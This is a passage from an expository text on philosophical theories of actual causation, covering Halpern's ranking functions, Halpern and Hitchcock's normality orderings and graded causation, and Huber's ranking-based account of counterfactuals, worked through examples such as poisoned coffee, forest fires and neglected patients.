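For example, the lowest rank of a world where Tweety is a flying penguin is 4, so the rank of flying given that Tweety is a penguin is 4 − 1 = 3. The rank of not flying given the same condition is 1 − 1 = 0. A person with these ranks who learned that Tweety is a penguin would conclude that Tweety cannot fly.

Ranks also give a precise meaning to "if p then typically q". This is true if q holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p holds, that is, if κ(not q|p) is greater than 0. In the table, Tweety flies in the lowest-ranked worlds where Tweety is a bird, but not in the lowest-ranked worlds where Tweety is a penguin. "If Tweety is a bird, Tweety typically flies" and "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety typically does not fly" are therefore both true without contradiction, even though all penguins are birds in the worlds this person takes seriously. A universal statement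 such as "all birds fly" could not allow for the exception.

### Ranks and probabilities

The rules for ranks resemble those for probabilities, with the minimum replacing addition and addition replacing multiplication:

| Ranks | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B)) | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B exclude each other |
| κ(A) = 0 or κ(not A) = 0 | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A) | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) |

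Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, explain the resemblance by treating ranks as orders of magnitude of probability. An event has rank n if its probability is of the same order as εⁿ, where ε is a positive number very close to zero. An event of rank 1 is therefore unlikely, and an event of rank 2 is far less likely.

Suppose the probability of an antidote in the coffee is 3ε and the probability of poison is 5ε². Their ranks are 1 and 2. When ε is tiny, 5ε² is negligible next to 3ε, so the probability of finding at least one of them is of order ε and has rank 1, the smaller of the two ranks. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is 15ε³, which has rank 3, the sum of the two ranks. The constants 3, 5 and 15 don't affect the ranks.

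A drawback of this approximation, which Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge, is that many small probabilities never add up to a large one. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, one ticket must win. If "this ticket will win" has rank 1 for every ticket, then "some ticket will win" also has rank 1, which means disbelieving something certain. The only way to treat the tickets alike and avoid this is to give each of them rank 0, which leaves no opinion about whether any particular ticket will lose.

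Kern-Isberner and colleagues warn against treating ranks as probabilities at all. They want a theory in which anyone who believes two statements also believes their conjunction. Ranks guarantee this, but defining belief as high probability does not, because two statements can each be probable enough to believe while their conjunction is not.

Halpern describes higher-ranked worlds as less likely, which suits statistical normality. But where most drivers speed, a ranking based on probability would make speeding more normal than obeying the limit, while a ranking based on the law would make it less normal. The mathematics of ranks works equally well for both, so a modeller has to choose between them on other grounds.

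### Halpern's rule

In 2008 Halpern combined a causal model with a ranking function to form an extended causal model. His definition keeps the clauses of the 2005 definition and adds one requirement to the necessity condition. That condition looks for an altered situation in which the outcome does not happen. Halpern requires that a world with those alterations have a rank no higher than that of the actual world:

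κ(witness world) ≤ κ(actual world).

He left the sufficiency condition as it was. The new requirement was meant to capture Kahneman and Miller's observation that people find it easier to undo the exceptional features of a situation than the routine ones. Halpern and Pearl had already used ranks for another purpose in their 2001 paper, where an event was a cause "at rank k" if k was the lowest rank of any world that showed it to be a cause. They dropped the idea from the 2005 version.

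In the disjunctive forest fire, suppose lightning and a dropped match are each somewhat abnormal. A world with neither has rank 0, a world with just one has rank 1, and the actual world, with both, has rank 2. The match and the lightning have the same witness world, in which neither occurs and the forest does not burn. Its rank of 0 is below the actual world's rank of 2, so both remain causes.

The rule also distinguishes the match from the oxygen. Suppose that striking a match has rank 1 and an absence of oxygen adds 3. The actual world, with a struck match and oxygen, has rank 1. The witness for the match, with oxygen but no struck match, has rank 0 and is allowed. The witness for the oxygen, with a struck match but no oxygen, has rank 4, so the rule excludes it, and oxygen is not a cause. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, the world without oxygen would have the lower rank,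 and oxygen would be a cause.

Under this definition, an event can pass the but-for test without being a cause, which Halpern's other definitions do not allow. The oxygen, for example, does not count as even a minor cause of the fire, a conclusion Mill and Lewis would reject.

The ranking also has to respect the equations to some extent. Halpern's wording requires only that the altered values hold in some sufficiently normal world. Without further limits, this world could be an impossible one in which the victim drinks poison with no antidote and lives. Huber suggests that worlds that break a structural equation should generally be less normal than worlds that obey them all. In their later paper, Halpern and Hitchcock avoid the problem by comparing the actual world with the world that the intervention would produce.

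### The antidote with numbers

Halpern illustrates ranks with a model in which people do not typically put poison or antidote in coffee. Worlds with neither have rank 0, worlds with one of them have rank 1, and worlds with both have rank 2. He says that, with this ranking, the antidote is not a cause of survival, because the world with poison is less normal than the actual one.

But the actual world, with antidote and no poison, has rank 1, and so does the witness world, with poison and no antidote. The rule allows ties, so the witness is acceptable and the antidote is still a cause.

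Halpern's intended answer requires poison to be less normal than antidote. Goldszmidt and Pearl's method can produce such a ranking. It starts with rules of thumb that can differ in strength. A world that breaks a rule of strength δ must have a rank at least δ + 1 higher than that of the most normal world to which the rule applies. Each world then gets the lowest rank that the rules permit. If "people typically do not put antidote in coffee" has strength 0 and "people typically do not put poison in coffee" has strength 1, the antidote must have a rank of at least 1 and the poison a rank of at least 2.

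| World | Outcome | Halpern's sample ranks | Ranks with a firmer rule against poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison, no antidote | Victim survives | 0 | 0 |
| No poison, antidote (actual) | Victim survives | 1 | 1 |
| Poison, no antidote (witness) | Victim dies | 1 | 2 |
| Poison and antidote | Victim survives | 2 | 2 |

Under the ranking in the last column, the witness world has rank 2 and the actual world has rank 1. The rule therefore excludes the witness, so the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it is not a cause either. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive.

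The fire and coffee cases now differ because showing that the match was a cause means removing two abnormal events from the actual world, while showing that the antidote was a cause means removing one abnormal event and adding a more abnormal one.

It is less clear why poisoning should count as more abnormal. In an ordinary café, it may be enough that poisoning is both wrong and rare. Some readers objected that poisoning a drink is typical behaviour for an assassin. Halpern and Hitchcock replied that it is still immoral, and unusual from the victim's point of view.

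The reply does not remove the difficulty. In a royal court where attempted poisonings happen every week and antidotes are rarely used, one could reasonably give poison a rank of 1 and antidote a rank of 2. If the assassin holds back on the one day that the bodyguard adds an antidote, the witness world is more normal than the actual world, and the antidote counts as a cause of survival even though there was no poison in the cup. How often other people poison coffee seems irrelevant to whether this antidote did anything.

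Halpern and Hitchcock later admitted that ranking the actual world as more normal than the poisoned one "does not seem so natural". They preferred to say that the two worlds cannot be compared in normality, which is impossible if worlds are ranked. They also mentioned a solution that does not use normality and instead adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison.

Another of Hall's examples does not need this adjustment. A family sleeps peacefully while police watch the neighbourhood. No thieves come, but if they had, the police would have caught them. The equation is again a maximum, since the night is peaceful if there are no thieves or if there are police. If police normally keep watch and thieves normally stay away, the actual world has rank 0. The witness world has thieves and no police, so it has a higher rank, and the police therefore do not count as a cause of the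 peaceful night.

### Why the rule allows ties

Halpern at first considered requiring the witness world to be strictly more normal than the actual world, but changed his mind because of examples like the following election. Suppose that candidate A beats candidate B by 6 votes to 5. If any one of A's supporters had voted for B, B would have won, so each of the six seems to be a cause of A's victory. But it is natural to treat every pattern of votes as equally normal, in which case no world is strictly more normal than the actual one, and no voter would be a cause under the strict rule. If the witness world only has to be at least as normal as the actual world, all six voters are causes.

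The sample ranking for the coffee, by contrast, favours a strict rule. Such a rule would exclude the witness, since 1 is not less than 1, and would give the answer Halpern wanted. So no rule about ties can give the intended answers for both the election and the coffee on these rankings. Since the votes seem equally normal, it is more reasonable to change the ranks of poison and antidote.

All of these comparisons depend only on which of two worlds has the higher rank, so a rank of 100 for poison would give the same result as a rank of 2. The sizes of the gaps matter in Spohn's theory because they determine how beliefs change with new evidence. Halpern says that he chose ranking functions "for definiteness" and that several other ways of representing typicality would have worked as well.

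### The staged poisoning

Conditional ranks are useful when the normality of one event depends on another, as in the example of Assistant and Buddy. The coffee contains both antidote and poison in the actual world, but only poison in the witness world. Halpern says that Buddy, who is normally law-abiding, would not normally add poison unless Assistant had added the antidote. He therefore ranks the witness world as less normal than the actual one, so the antidote is not a cause of survival.

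Suppose that adding the antidote has rank 1, and that Buddy's adding poison has rank 1 given the antidote and rank 3 without it. By the rule for conjunctions, the actual world has rank 1 + 1 = 2. The witness world has rank 0 + 3 = 3, so it is excluded as less normal than the actual world. If Buddy is a real assassin who would poison the coffee with or without an antidote, the rank of poison without antidote might be 1. The witness world then has rank 0 + 1 = 1, and the antidote is a cause of survival. This is the right result, because here the antidote saved the victim from a threat that already existed.

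The ranking has to make poison without antidote more abnormal than both parts of the actual plot combined. Mere reluctance on Buddy's part to act alone would not be enough. If poison without antidote had rank 2, that world would tie with the actual one, and the staged antidote would be a cause.

Hitchcock represented the plot differently, using an equation that makes Buddy's adding the poison depend on Assistant's adding the antidote. That makes the antidote a cause of the poisoning. Halpern doubts that people would agree. He thinks Assistant only created circumstances in which Buddy was willing to act, and that a statement about what Buddy normally does captures this better. The same fact about Buddy can therefore go into either the equations or the ranks, and the choice affects which events count as causes.

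### The hundred doctors

Billy is in hospital on Monday with a mild illness that a dose of medicine would cure. The doctor responsible for him forgets to give it, and Billy is still sick on Tuesday. Any of the hospital's other 99 doctors could also have treated him. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 failures to treat Billy pass the but-for test, so the 2005 definition counts each of them as a cause of his continued sickness.

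A modeller could leave the other doctors out, but might need them to describe what happened to their own patients. Dismissing treatment by doctor 2 as too far-fetched wouldn't help either, because whether it is reasonable to consider depends on the situation. If doctor 2 had been responsible for Billy and had forgotten him, one would need to consider it.

Halpern uses two statements about what is typical. A doctor typically does not treat a patient picked at random, but a doctor who is responsible for Billy typically does treat him. He represents them with these ranks:

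| Rank | Worlds | Number of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No doctor is responsible for Billy, and none treats him | 1 |
| 1 | One doctor is responsible for Billy and treats him | 100 |
| 2 | One doctor is responsible for Billy, and nobody treats him | 100 |
| 3 | One doctor is responsible for Billy, and a different doctor treats him | 9,900 |

Doctor 1 is responsible for Billy and nobody treats him, so the actual world has rank 2. The witness world for doctor 1's omission, in which doctor 1 treats Billy, has rank 1, so the omission is a cause. The witness world for doctor 2's omission, in which doctor 2 treats Billy although doctor 1 is responsible for him, has rank 3, so doctor 2's omission is not a cause. The same is true of the other 98 doctors' omissions.

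Halpern says that the model also gives the right answer when doctor 1 does treat Billy and he recovers. The actual world then has rank 1, and Halpern's witness is the world of rank 0, where nobody is responsible for Billy and nobody treats him. The treatment is therefore a cause of the recovery.

However, this witness changes who is responsible for Billy as well as who treats him. If doctor 1 stayed responsible but did not treat Billy, the witness would have rank 2, and the rule would exclude it. But if the assignment of doctors can change, the verdict on the other 99 doctors no longer holds. A world where doctor 2 is responsible for Billy and treats him has rank 1, below the actual world's rank of 2, so doctor 2's omission becomes a cause. The sufficiency condition does not prevent this, because Billy stays sick if nobody treats him, no matter who is responsible. Halpern's two verdicts thus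 depend on letting the assignment change in one case and holding it fixed in the other.

Huber proposes a separate ranking function for each context, because what is normal varies with the context. One could then make the assignment of doctors part of the fixed context. When doctor 1 is responsible for Billy, treatment by doctor 1 could have rank 0, no treatment rank 1, and treatment by someone else rank 2. If nobody treats Billy, only doctor 1's omission is a cause, as Halpern wanted. But if doctor 1 treats Billy, the treatment is not a cause of his recovery, because the actual world has rank 0 and the world without treatment has rank 1.

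The same problem arises when the sun warms a rock. If the actual world has rank 0, the rule allows a witness only if it also has rank 0. This correctly excludes the police as a cause of the peaceful night, but it also excludes the sun as a cause of the rock's warmth, since a day without sunshine would be less normal. A referee of Halpern and Hitchcock's paper worried that, on their account, a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. Halpern and Hitchcock reply, as they do to Mill and Lewis, that actual causation is meant to be more selective than the equations. Their reply implies that the medicine did not cause Billy's recovery, even though the recovery depended on it, but most people would surely say that it did.

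## Graded causation and partial orderings of normality

Ranks put any two worlds in order of normality, so a modeller who uses them must decide whether poison in the coffee is more abnormal than an antidote, even if nothing in the story settles the question. In their 2015 paper on graded causation, Halpern and Hitchcock replaced ranks with an ordering that can leave such questions open. They also used this ordering to compare the causes of an outcome, so that one event can be more of a cause than another.

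### Worlds that cannot be compared

The new ordering is a partial preorder on worlds, where s ≽ t means that s is at least as normal as t. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ≽ t and t ≽ u, then s ≽ u. If s ≽ t but not t ≽ s, then s is more normal than t, written s ≻ t. If s ≽ t and t ≽ s, the two worlds are equally normal, written s ≡ t. If neither holds, they are incomparable.

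Any ranking function κ gives an ordering of this kind, in which s ≽ t whenever κ(s) ≤ κ(t), but such an ordering never leaves two worlds incomparable. Halpern and Hitchcock think people may reasonably refuse to compare worlds when different kinds of normality are involved, or when the worlds differ in how different people or objects behave.

The revised test keeps the clauses of the 2005 definition and adds one condition to the necessity clause:

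witness world ≽ actual world.

A witness world passes if it is exactly as normal as the actual world, as it did under Halpern's 2008 rule, so all six voters in the 6–5 election are still causes. It fails if the two worlds are incomparable.

Halpern and Hitchcock give rough guidelines for ordering worlds. One world is more normal than another if some variables take more typical values in it and none takes a less typical value. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to weigh one respect against the other. They also assume that variables typically obey the structural equations, so the consequences of typical events are typical too.

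In the coffee example, the actual world contains antidote but no poison, and the witness world contains poison but no antidote. Neither substance typically goes into coffee, so each world is more typical than the other in one respect. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, so the witness world is ruled out and the antidote is not a cause of the victim's survival. This result no longer depends on which substance is rarer. It holds even in a royal court where poisonings outnumber antidotes, provided that both remain atypical.

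The proviso matters, though. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) asks whether people would judge the case differently if poisoning were common or accepted practice. If poison were the typical value, the witness world would be more normal than the actual one in both respects, so the antidote would count as a cause of survival even though there was still no poison to neutralise.

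### Comparing causes by their best witnesses

An event can have several witness worlds, because the 2005 definition allows changes to variables outside the causal path. A witness is a best witness for a cause if no other witness for the same cause is more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock grade causes by their best witnesses. They expect people to be more willing to call an event a cause when its best witness is more normal, and less willing when a rival cause has a witness that is at least as normal. This grading was meant to fit experiments in which people rated one person's act as less of a cause when another person's act, also needed for the outcome, broke a rule.

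One of their examples shows how the choice of witness matters. A lit match aboard a ship ignites some rum, the fire spreads to other flammable material, and the ship burns. Lloyd's, which insured the ship, suffers a large loss that ruins a mentally unstable executive, who then kills himself. Suppose the match, the rum, the other flammable material, the insurance and the executive's instability are all atypical.

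We can show that the financial loss was a cause of the suicide by choosing a witness world without the match, the rum, the flammable material or the insurance. If Lloyd's had somehow lost the money anyway, the executive would still have killed himself, so these changes satisfy the sufficiency condition. His instability is then the only abnormal feature left in the witness world. To show that the match was a cause, we have to leave the other four conditions in place, because the match would not have led to the suicide without all of them. The best witness for the match is therefore less normal than the best witness for the loss, so the match is less of a cause.

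On this account, causation weakens when a chain needs many abnormal circumstances to run from start to finish, not simply because the chain is long. The match still counts as a cause, since its witness is more normal than the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock say that the law would not hold anyone causally responsible for so remote a consequence, but their ordering only makes the match a weaker cause.

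Causes can also be graded without comparing how normal their witnesses are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes a measure that Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Each voter in an 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, because five others must switch before a single vote matters, while each winning voter in a 6–5 election has a degree of 1. The match and the oxygen both have a degree of 1, so this measure alone cannot explain why people prefer the match.

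### The unwatered flowers

A homeowner is on holiday in hot, dry weather. The next-door neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot and 0 if it is cool, let W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if they die and 0 if not. The equation is

D = H × (1 − W).

In the actual world, H = 1, W = 0 and D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbour had watered them, so the heat and the omission both pass the but-for test. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about whether the omission caused the flowers to die.

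The witness world for the heat has cool weather and no watering, and the witness world for the omission has hot weather and watering. Halpern and Hitchcock represent four views by ordering these two worlds and the actual world differently.

| View of omissions | Ordering | Is the failure to water a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Helen Beebee, Michael Moore) | cool, unwatered ≻ actual ≻ hot, watered | No |
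| Secondary causes (Phil Dowe, Ned Hall) | cool, unwatered ≻ hot, watered ≽ actual | Yes, but less than the heat |
| Always causes (David Lewis, Jonathan Schaffer) | cool, unwatered ≡ hot, watered ≽ actual | Yes, as much as the heat |
| Causes only when an action was owed (Sarah McGrath) | hot, watered ≽ actual if the neighbour owed it; otherwise actual ≻ hot, watered | Only if the neighbour owed it |

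If omissions are always causes, every other neighbour who didn't water the flowers is also a cause of their death, including those whom nobody asked. McGrath's view avoids this result. The neighbour might be obliged to water the flowers because of a promise, or because the two households have agreed to water each other's flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock add that it might be enough that the neighbour sees the flowers wilting, knows how much the owner loves them, and could easily water them.

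The view that omissions are never causes has its own difficulty, because it is not always clear what counts as an omission. An action hero who survives poison gas by holding their breath could be described as acting or as merely failing to breathe.

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest that someone who thinks omissions are always causes might see a much smaller gap in normality between the two witness worlds, rather than none. But a preorder records only which of two worlds is more normal, not by how much, so it can't represent the size of a gap. Ranks can differ by larger or smaller amounts, so in this respect they would suit graded causation better.

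The philosopher Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbour who has agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. Watering is then prescriptively normal but statistically abnormal. If this conflict makes the world where the neighbour waters the flowers incomparable with the actual world, it cannot serve as a witness, and the neighbour's omission is not a cause at all. That seems too lenient towards someone who broke a promise. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbour would be no less morally culpable, but that people would attribute some of the causation to the homeowner for choosing such an unreliable person. To get this result, the modeller would have to treat the two worlds as comparable.

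The four orderings reproduce each side's conclusions, but not always the reasons for them. Someone who thinks that absences cannot cause anything would still think so after learning that the neighbour had signed a contract, even though the contract makes the failure to water abnormal. To represent this view, the modeller must treat the failure to water as normal whatever the neighbour had agreed to do.

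### The spilled gasoline

Anne negligently spills gasoline, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire starts. According to Hart and Honoré, whether Anne legally caused the fire depends on Bob's state of mind. Her negligence is a cause if Bob was careless and did not notice the gasoline, but not if he threw the cigarette maliciously.

Halpern and Hitchcock's model has variables for Anne's negligence, the spill, Bob's carelessness, Bob's malice, the thrown cigarette and the fire. Anne spills the gasoline if she is negligent. If there is gasoline on the ground, Bob throws the cigarette only if he is careless or malicious. The fire needs both the spill and the cigarette.

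The ordering has to compare two people's faults. Under the usual guideline, a world with only Anne's fault and a world with only Bob's would be incomparable, and neither person would be more of a cause than the other. Halpern and Hitchcock make an exception because the law already grades states of mind by culpability, from reasonable conduct through negligence and recklessness to intended harm. They treat Bob's carelessness as the least abnormal of the three faults, Anne's negligence as more abnormal, and Bob's malice as the most abnormal.

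| Bob's state of mind | Fault left in Anne's best witness | Fault left in Bob's best witness | Greater cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Bob's carelessness | Anne's negligence | Anne |
| Malicious | Bob's malice | Anne's negligence | Bob |

To show that Anne's negligence was a cause, we remove it and leave Bob's fault in place. This witness is fairly normal if Bob was merely careless and much less normal if he was malicious. The witness for Bob's fault contains only Anne's negligence in both cases. Anne therefore ranks above a careless Bob and below a malicious one, although her own conduct is the same. Ranking her above a careless Bob assumes that carelessness is less abnormal than negligence. The legal scale does not obviously support this, since carelessness is ordinarily a form of negligence. If the two faults were equally abnormal, Anne and a careless Bob would be equally good causes.

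Halpern and Hitchcock present this as a model of the legal doctrine, but it does not reproduce the legal verdict. Anne's witness removes one fault from the actual world and adds none, so it is more normal than the actual world whether Bob is careless or malicious. Anne therefore remains a cause in the model in both cases, whereas the law clears her when Bob is malicious.

A court could try to solve this by holding only the greatest cause responsible. That would clear Anne when Bob is malicious, but it would also clear Bob when he is careless. It would give the wrong answer for the car left unlocked overnight in New York as well. Theft is more culpable than forgetting to lock a door, but Hart and Honoré still count leaving the car unlocked as a cause of its loss.

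### The staged poisoning

Halpern and Hitchcock retell the staged poisoning with two bodyguards as the plotters. The second adds poison only after the first has added the antidote. Let A be 1 if the first adds the antidote, P be 1 if the second adds the poison, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Then

P = A and S = max(A, 1 − P).

In the actual world, all three variables are 1. The witness for the antidote is the world with poison and no antidote, where A = 0, P = 1 and S = 0.

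A natural choice for the typical value of both A and P is 0. The witness then has a more typical value of A than the actual world and the same value of P, so it is more normal. The antidote therefore counts as a cause of survival, contrary to most people's judgement.

Halpern and Hitchcock locate the mistake in treating P as if its value did not depend on A. They say that the ordering should compare the ways in which the second bodyguard's behaviour might depend on the first's. From most to least typical, these are:

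1. The second bodyguard never adds poison (benign intentions).
2. The second bodyguard adds poison only if the antidote is already there (deceitful intentions).
3. The second bodyguard adds poison regardless (murderous intentions).

The actual world fits deceitful intentions, but the witness, a world with poison and no antidote, requires murderous ones. The witness is more typical than the actual world in lacking the antidote, but less typical in how the poison depends on the antidote. The two worlds are therefore incomparable in normality, so the antidote is not a cause.

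This improves on the treatment with ranks, where poison without antidote had to be more abnormal than both parts of the actual plot combined. Here it is enough that murder is less typical than deceit. When the second bodyguard really is a murderer, the antidote also correctly counts as a cause of survival under this ordering. The poison then depends on the antidote in the same way in both worlds, so the witness is more normal than the actual world.

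In this example, the modeller has to make an exception to the assumption that variables typically obey the equations. The equation is P = A, but the most typical behaviour is never to add poison. Halpern and Hitchcock can avoid the exception by adding a variable for the second bodyguard's intentions, which determines how P depends on A. They conjecture that a modeller can always construct such a variable, but warn that it may not correspond to anything real.

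### Normal events as causes

Like the rule for ranks, the revised test does not count an event as a cause if its absence would make the world less normal. A referee of Halpern and Hitchcock's paper gave the example of a dam that holds during abnormally heavy rain and saves a town from flooding. If dams typically hold, a world in which this one breaks is less normal than the actual world, so the dam's holding does not count as a cause of the town's being spared.

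Halpern and Hitchcock reply, as they do for the bodyguards, that what is typical for one variable can depend on the value of another. Dams typically hold in ordinary weather, but a break would not be atypical in such heavy rain. The witness world can then be as normal as the actual one, so the dam's holding can be a cause.

This works only if there was a real chance that the dam would break. If the engineers had built it to withstand far worse storms, a break would be atypical even in this rain, so the dam's holding would not be a cause of the town's safety. It would be strange if making a dam stronger could stop its holding from counting as a cause.

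A better remedy is to drop the requirement that the witness be at least as normal as the actual world, and use normality only to compare causes. Halpern describes this option in his 2014 paper and again in his 2016 book, which gives the example of a gardener who waters some plants that then survive. According to Rosenberg and Glymour's review, also titled *Actual Causality*, Halpern accepts that the normality requirement is not met here, because a world where the gardener neglects the plants is less normal than one where the gardener waters them. But the world with the neglected plants is still more normal than one where the sun does not shine or the soil has no nutrients, so the watering is the greatest cause of the plants' survival.

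Dropping the requirement brings back the problem of the antidote. If no witness is too abnormal to count, the antidote and the assassin's restraint are equally good causes of survival, because they share a witness. The model contains no competing cause. In 2014 Halpern preferred to solve this by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison.

### The alternative in Halpern's book

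Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016) offers another way to incorporate normality, in response to a difficulty with his 2015 definition, which lets side variables be held only at their actual values. Billy's rock does not hit the bottle, because Suzy's shatters it first. The witness for Suzy's throw holds this fixed, so it is a world where Suzy does not throw and Billy throws but misses. Since Billy has perfect aim, that world may be less normal than the actual one. In that case Suzy's throw is not a cause by itself, and the cause is both throws together. The 2005 definition avoids this result because it allows a witness in which neither of them throws.

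The alternative orders sets of contexts instead of single worlds. A context fixes the outside factors, and the equations determine the rest, so no context can have Billy throw and miss in violation of his equation. To test Suzy's throw, Halpern compares the set of contexts where Suzy does not throw and the bottle stays whole with the set where she throws and it shatters. If the first set is at least as normal as the second, Suzy's throw can be a cause. The first set includes contexts where Billy does not throw either, which need not be abnormal.

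Rosenberg and Glymour object that this gives the right answer only if Billy probably does not throw or is a poor shot, which removes the point of the story. Halpern considers a version in which Billy is a rock-throwing machine, and answers that a failure to throw might be unlikely without being very abnormal. He treats one situation as more normal than another only if the difference is large. Rosenberg and Glymour ask how unlikely something has to be to count as abnormal, and Halpern's answer gives no threshold.

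The book also includes a case that none of these methods handles. A sets a switch to the left or right. B sees this and sets a second switch the same way, and a bulb lights because the two positions match. Halpern thinks that B's action caused the bulb to light and A's did not. He suggests looking at how much normality changes between the actual world and the witness. If B had chosen differently, only B would have departed from the equations. For A's choice to make a difference, A would have to choose differently and B would have to fail to copy A. The change in normality is smaller for B's action, so B's action is the better cause.

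Rosenberg and Glymour reply that, on this way of counting changes, holding another variable at its actual value counts against a witness, even though the 2015 definition relies on holding variables at their actual values. Counting changes also cannot distinguish the match from the oxygen, since removing either takes one change. They conclude that Halpern's successive proposals are ad hoc corrections, and that each fails on some case that an earlier one handled.

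Their criticism of the switch example seems right. But much of the trouble with the Suzy and Billy example comes from combining normality with the 2015 definition, so it counts less against the paper with Hitchcock, which uses the 2005 definition.

### The modeller's freedom

The reviewers' complaint is an instance of a wider objection, which Halpern himself raises in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. A modeller can make any causal claim false by treating the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. The modeller also has many orderings to choose from. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) consider a doctor who thinks about a patient's headache in terms of five yes-or-no variables. These give 32 worlds, with about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible strict orderings.

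A normality ordering can rule out a single event as a cause, but it cannot make an event a cause if it wasn't one already, because the normality condition is added to the existing conditions for causation. For example, no ordering can make Billy's throw a cause of the bottle's shattering in the model where Suzy's rock hits first.

Halpern and Hitchcock also expect the equations to determine most of the ordering. If a head injury would give the patient a headache, a world with both is more normal, other things being equal, than a world with the injury and no headache. The modeller then only has to list the exceptions and can be asked to justify each one.

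Halpern adds that psychology and the law provide independent evidence of what is normal. For example, if a seat belt does not meet the legal standard for strength, a court could judge it a cause of a death in a crash. If the belt meets the standard but breaks under extreme forces, the court would blame the circumstances of the crash. Such standards have to be identifiable before anyone decides what caused the outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule like "don't cause problems" would be useless, because applying it requires already knowing who caused the problem.

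These replies show how to defend an ordering, but they do not guarantee a single answer. In a laboratory that normally excludes oxygen, the ordering based on usual conditions makes oxygen a cause of a fire. Livengood suggested that people might still regard the match as the main cause, because it changes while the oxygen is simply present. Halpern and Hitchcock say one could capture this by treating the initial state as the default. Both orderings are reasonable, but they give different verdicts. Researchers can therefore test the theory only if they establish what people regard as normal before asking them about causes.

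Normality can also restrict a modeller's choice of variables. Suppose someone hums while a clock ticks. A modeller could add a variable for a rare fault that would stop the clock unless someone was humming. The fault has not occurred, and everything the old model implied is still true, but the humming is now a cause of the ticking under the 2005 definition, with a witness in which the fault occurs and nobody hums. Adding another variable can reverse this verdict, and Halpern proved in 2014 that the verdict can keep alternating indefinitely as a modeller adds more such variables.

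He also proved that the switching stops if it is abnormal for the new variables to depart from the equations. Any witness that needs the fault then fails the test, so a single event that was not a cause cannot become one. Halpern admits that this assumption is strong, because it requires the new variables to behave normally in the actual situation. But he thinks it is often reasonable, because people tend to leave things out of a model when they are as expected.

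### Whether causation becomes subjective

Huber describes normality as "partly subjective", which conflicts with the apparent objectivity of actual causation. Halpern and Hitchcock raise other worries besides disagreement and moral values. Societies create some norms, such as laws, and the context of a conversation may determine which norm applies when norms conflict. Normality also comes in degrees, which would make causation vague.

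They accept that actual causation has all of these features but deny that the structural equations have any of them. Anyone can in principle test an equation by intervening on the variables. This is a good reply for cases like the spilled gasoline. Two people who disagree about whether Anne caused the fire can still agree that there would have been no fire without the spill, and their disagreement is plausibly about how to treat Anne.

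The reply is less convincing in cases where nobody is responsible for anything. Halpern and Hitchcock's examples of actual causation include one neuron's firing causing another to fire, and it is hard to see why this should depend on anyone's norms. For philosophers who want to keep values out, they suggest that the ordering could treat a system's starting state as its default, or the way it develops when nothing disturbs it. A modeller could also make all worlds equally normal, in which case every witness passes the test and the definition is equivalent to the 2005 one.

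All of this relies on keeping normality separate from the equations. In Halpern and Hitchcock's framework, the normality ordering does not affect what would have happened if something had been different. Huber and the philosopher Peter Menzies let normality affect this, so on their accounts a disagreement about what is normal could become a disagreement about what depends on what.

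## Whether ranks can replace the structural equations

Halpern and Hitchcock's theory uses equations to determine what would have happened otherwise, and a separate normality ordering to determine which of those possibilities count. In *Structural Equations and Beyond*, Huber argues that ranks can do both. He thinks Halpern and Hitchcock had to add normality only because the equations determine too few counterfactuals (statements about what would have been the case).

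### Ranks as distances between worlds

In Huber's theory, each world has its own ranking function, which measures how far away the other worlds are. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true at a world if C holds in all the closest (lowest-ranked) worlds where A holds. Lewis proposed a similar rule in 1973, but he measured closeness by overall similarity, while Huber treats distance as a basic notion.

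Huber (2014), in *New foundations for counterfactuals*, argues that such distances must obey the rules for ranks. His argument rests on a principle he calls the Royal Rule, under which a perfectly rational person who knows only that the closest worlds where A holds are at distance n should disbelieve A to degree n. The rule is modelled on one of Lewis's about chance, by which someone who knows only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident of heads. Huber had argued earlier that rational degrees of disbelief obey the ranking rules, so distances that match them must obey those rules too. The argument gives distances a mathematical form but does not determine which worlds are close. Huber also left the defence of the Royal Rule to later work.

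Two constraints connect the distances to a causal model. The first, which Huber calls respect for the equations, is that if one world breaks all the equations another breaks, plus at least one more, it must have a higher rank. The second is that breaking an equation early in a causal chain counts for more than breaking any number of later ones. Suppose lightning causes a fire and the fire causes smoke. In a world with lightning but no smoke, either the fire failed to start or it burned without smoke. The world with the smokeless fire is closer because it breaks the later equation, so if there had been lightning but no smoke, there would have been a fire.

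This constraint is not enough by itself. In an example from Hitchcock, lightning has struck and the forest has burned, and the only equation is F = L. A world with neither lightning nor fire breaks no equation, while a world with lightning and no fire breaks one. The closest world without a fire is therefore one without lightning. This implies that lightning would not have struck if there had been no fire, which is wrong because preventing the fire could not have stopped the lightning that came before it.

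Huber's other constraint, focus on actuality, prevents this. It concerns the outside factors, which are the variables with no equation. A world that changes certain outside factors is closer to the actual world than one that changes those and one more. This constraint takes priority over respect for the equations. Lightning is an outside factor here, so the closest world without a fire is now one where lightning strikes and nothing burns.

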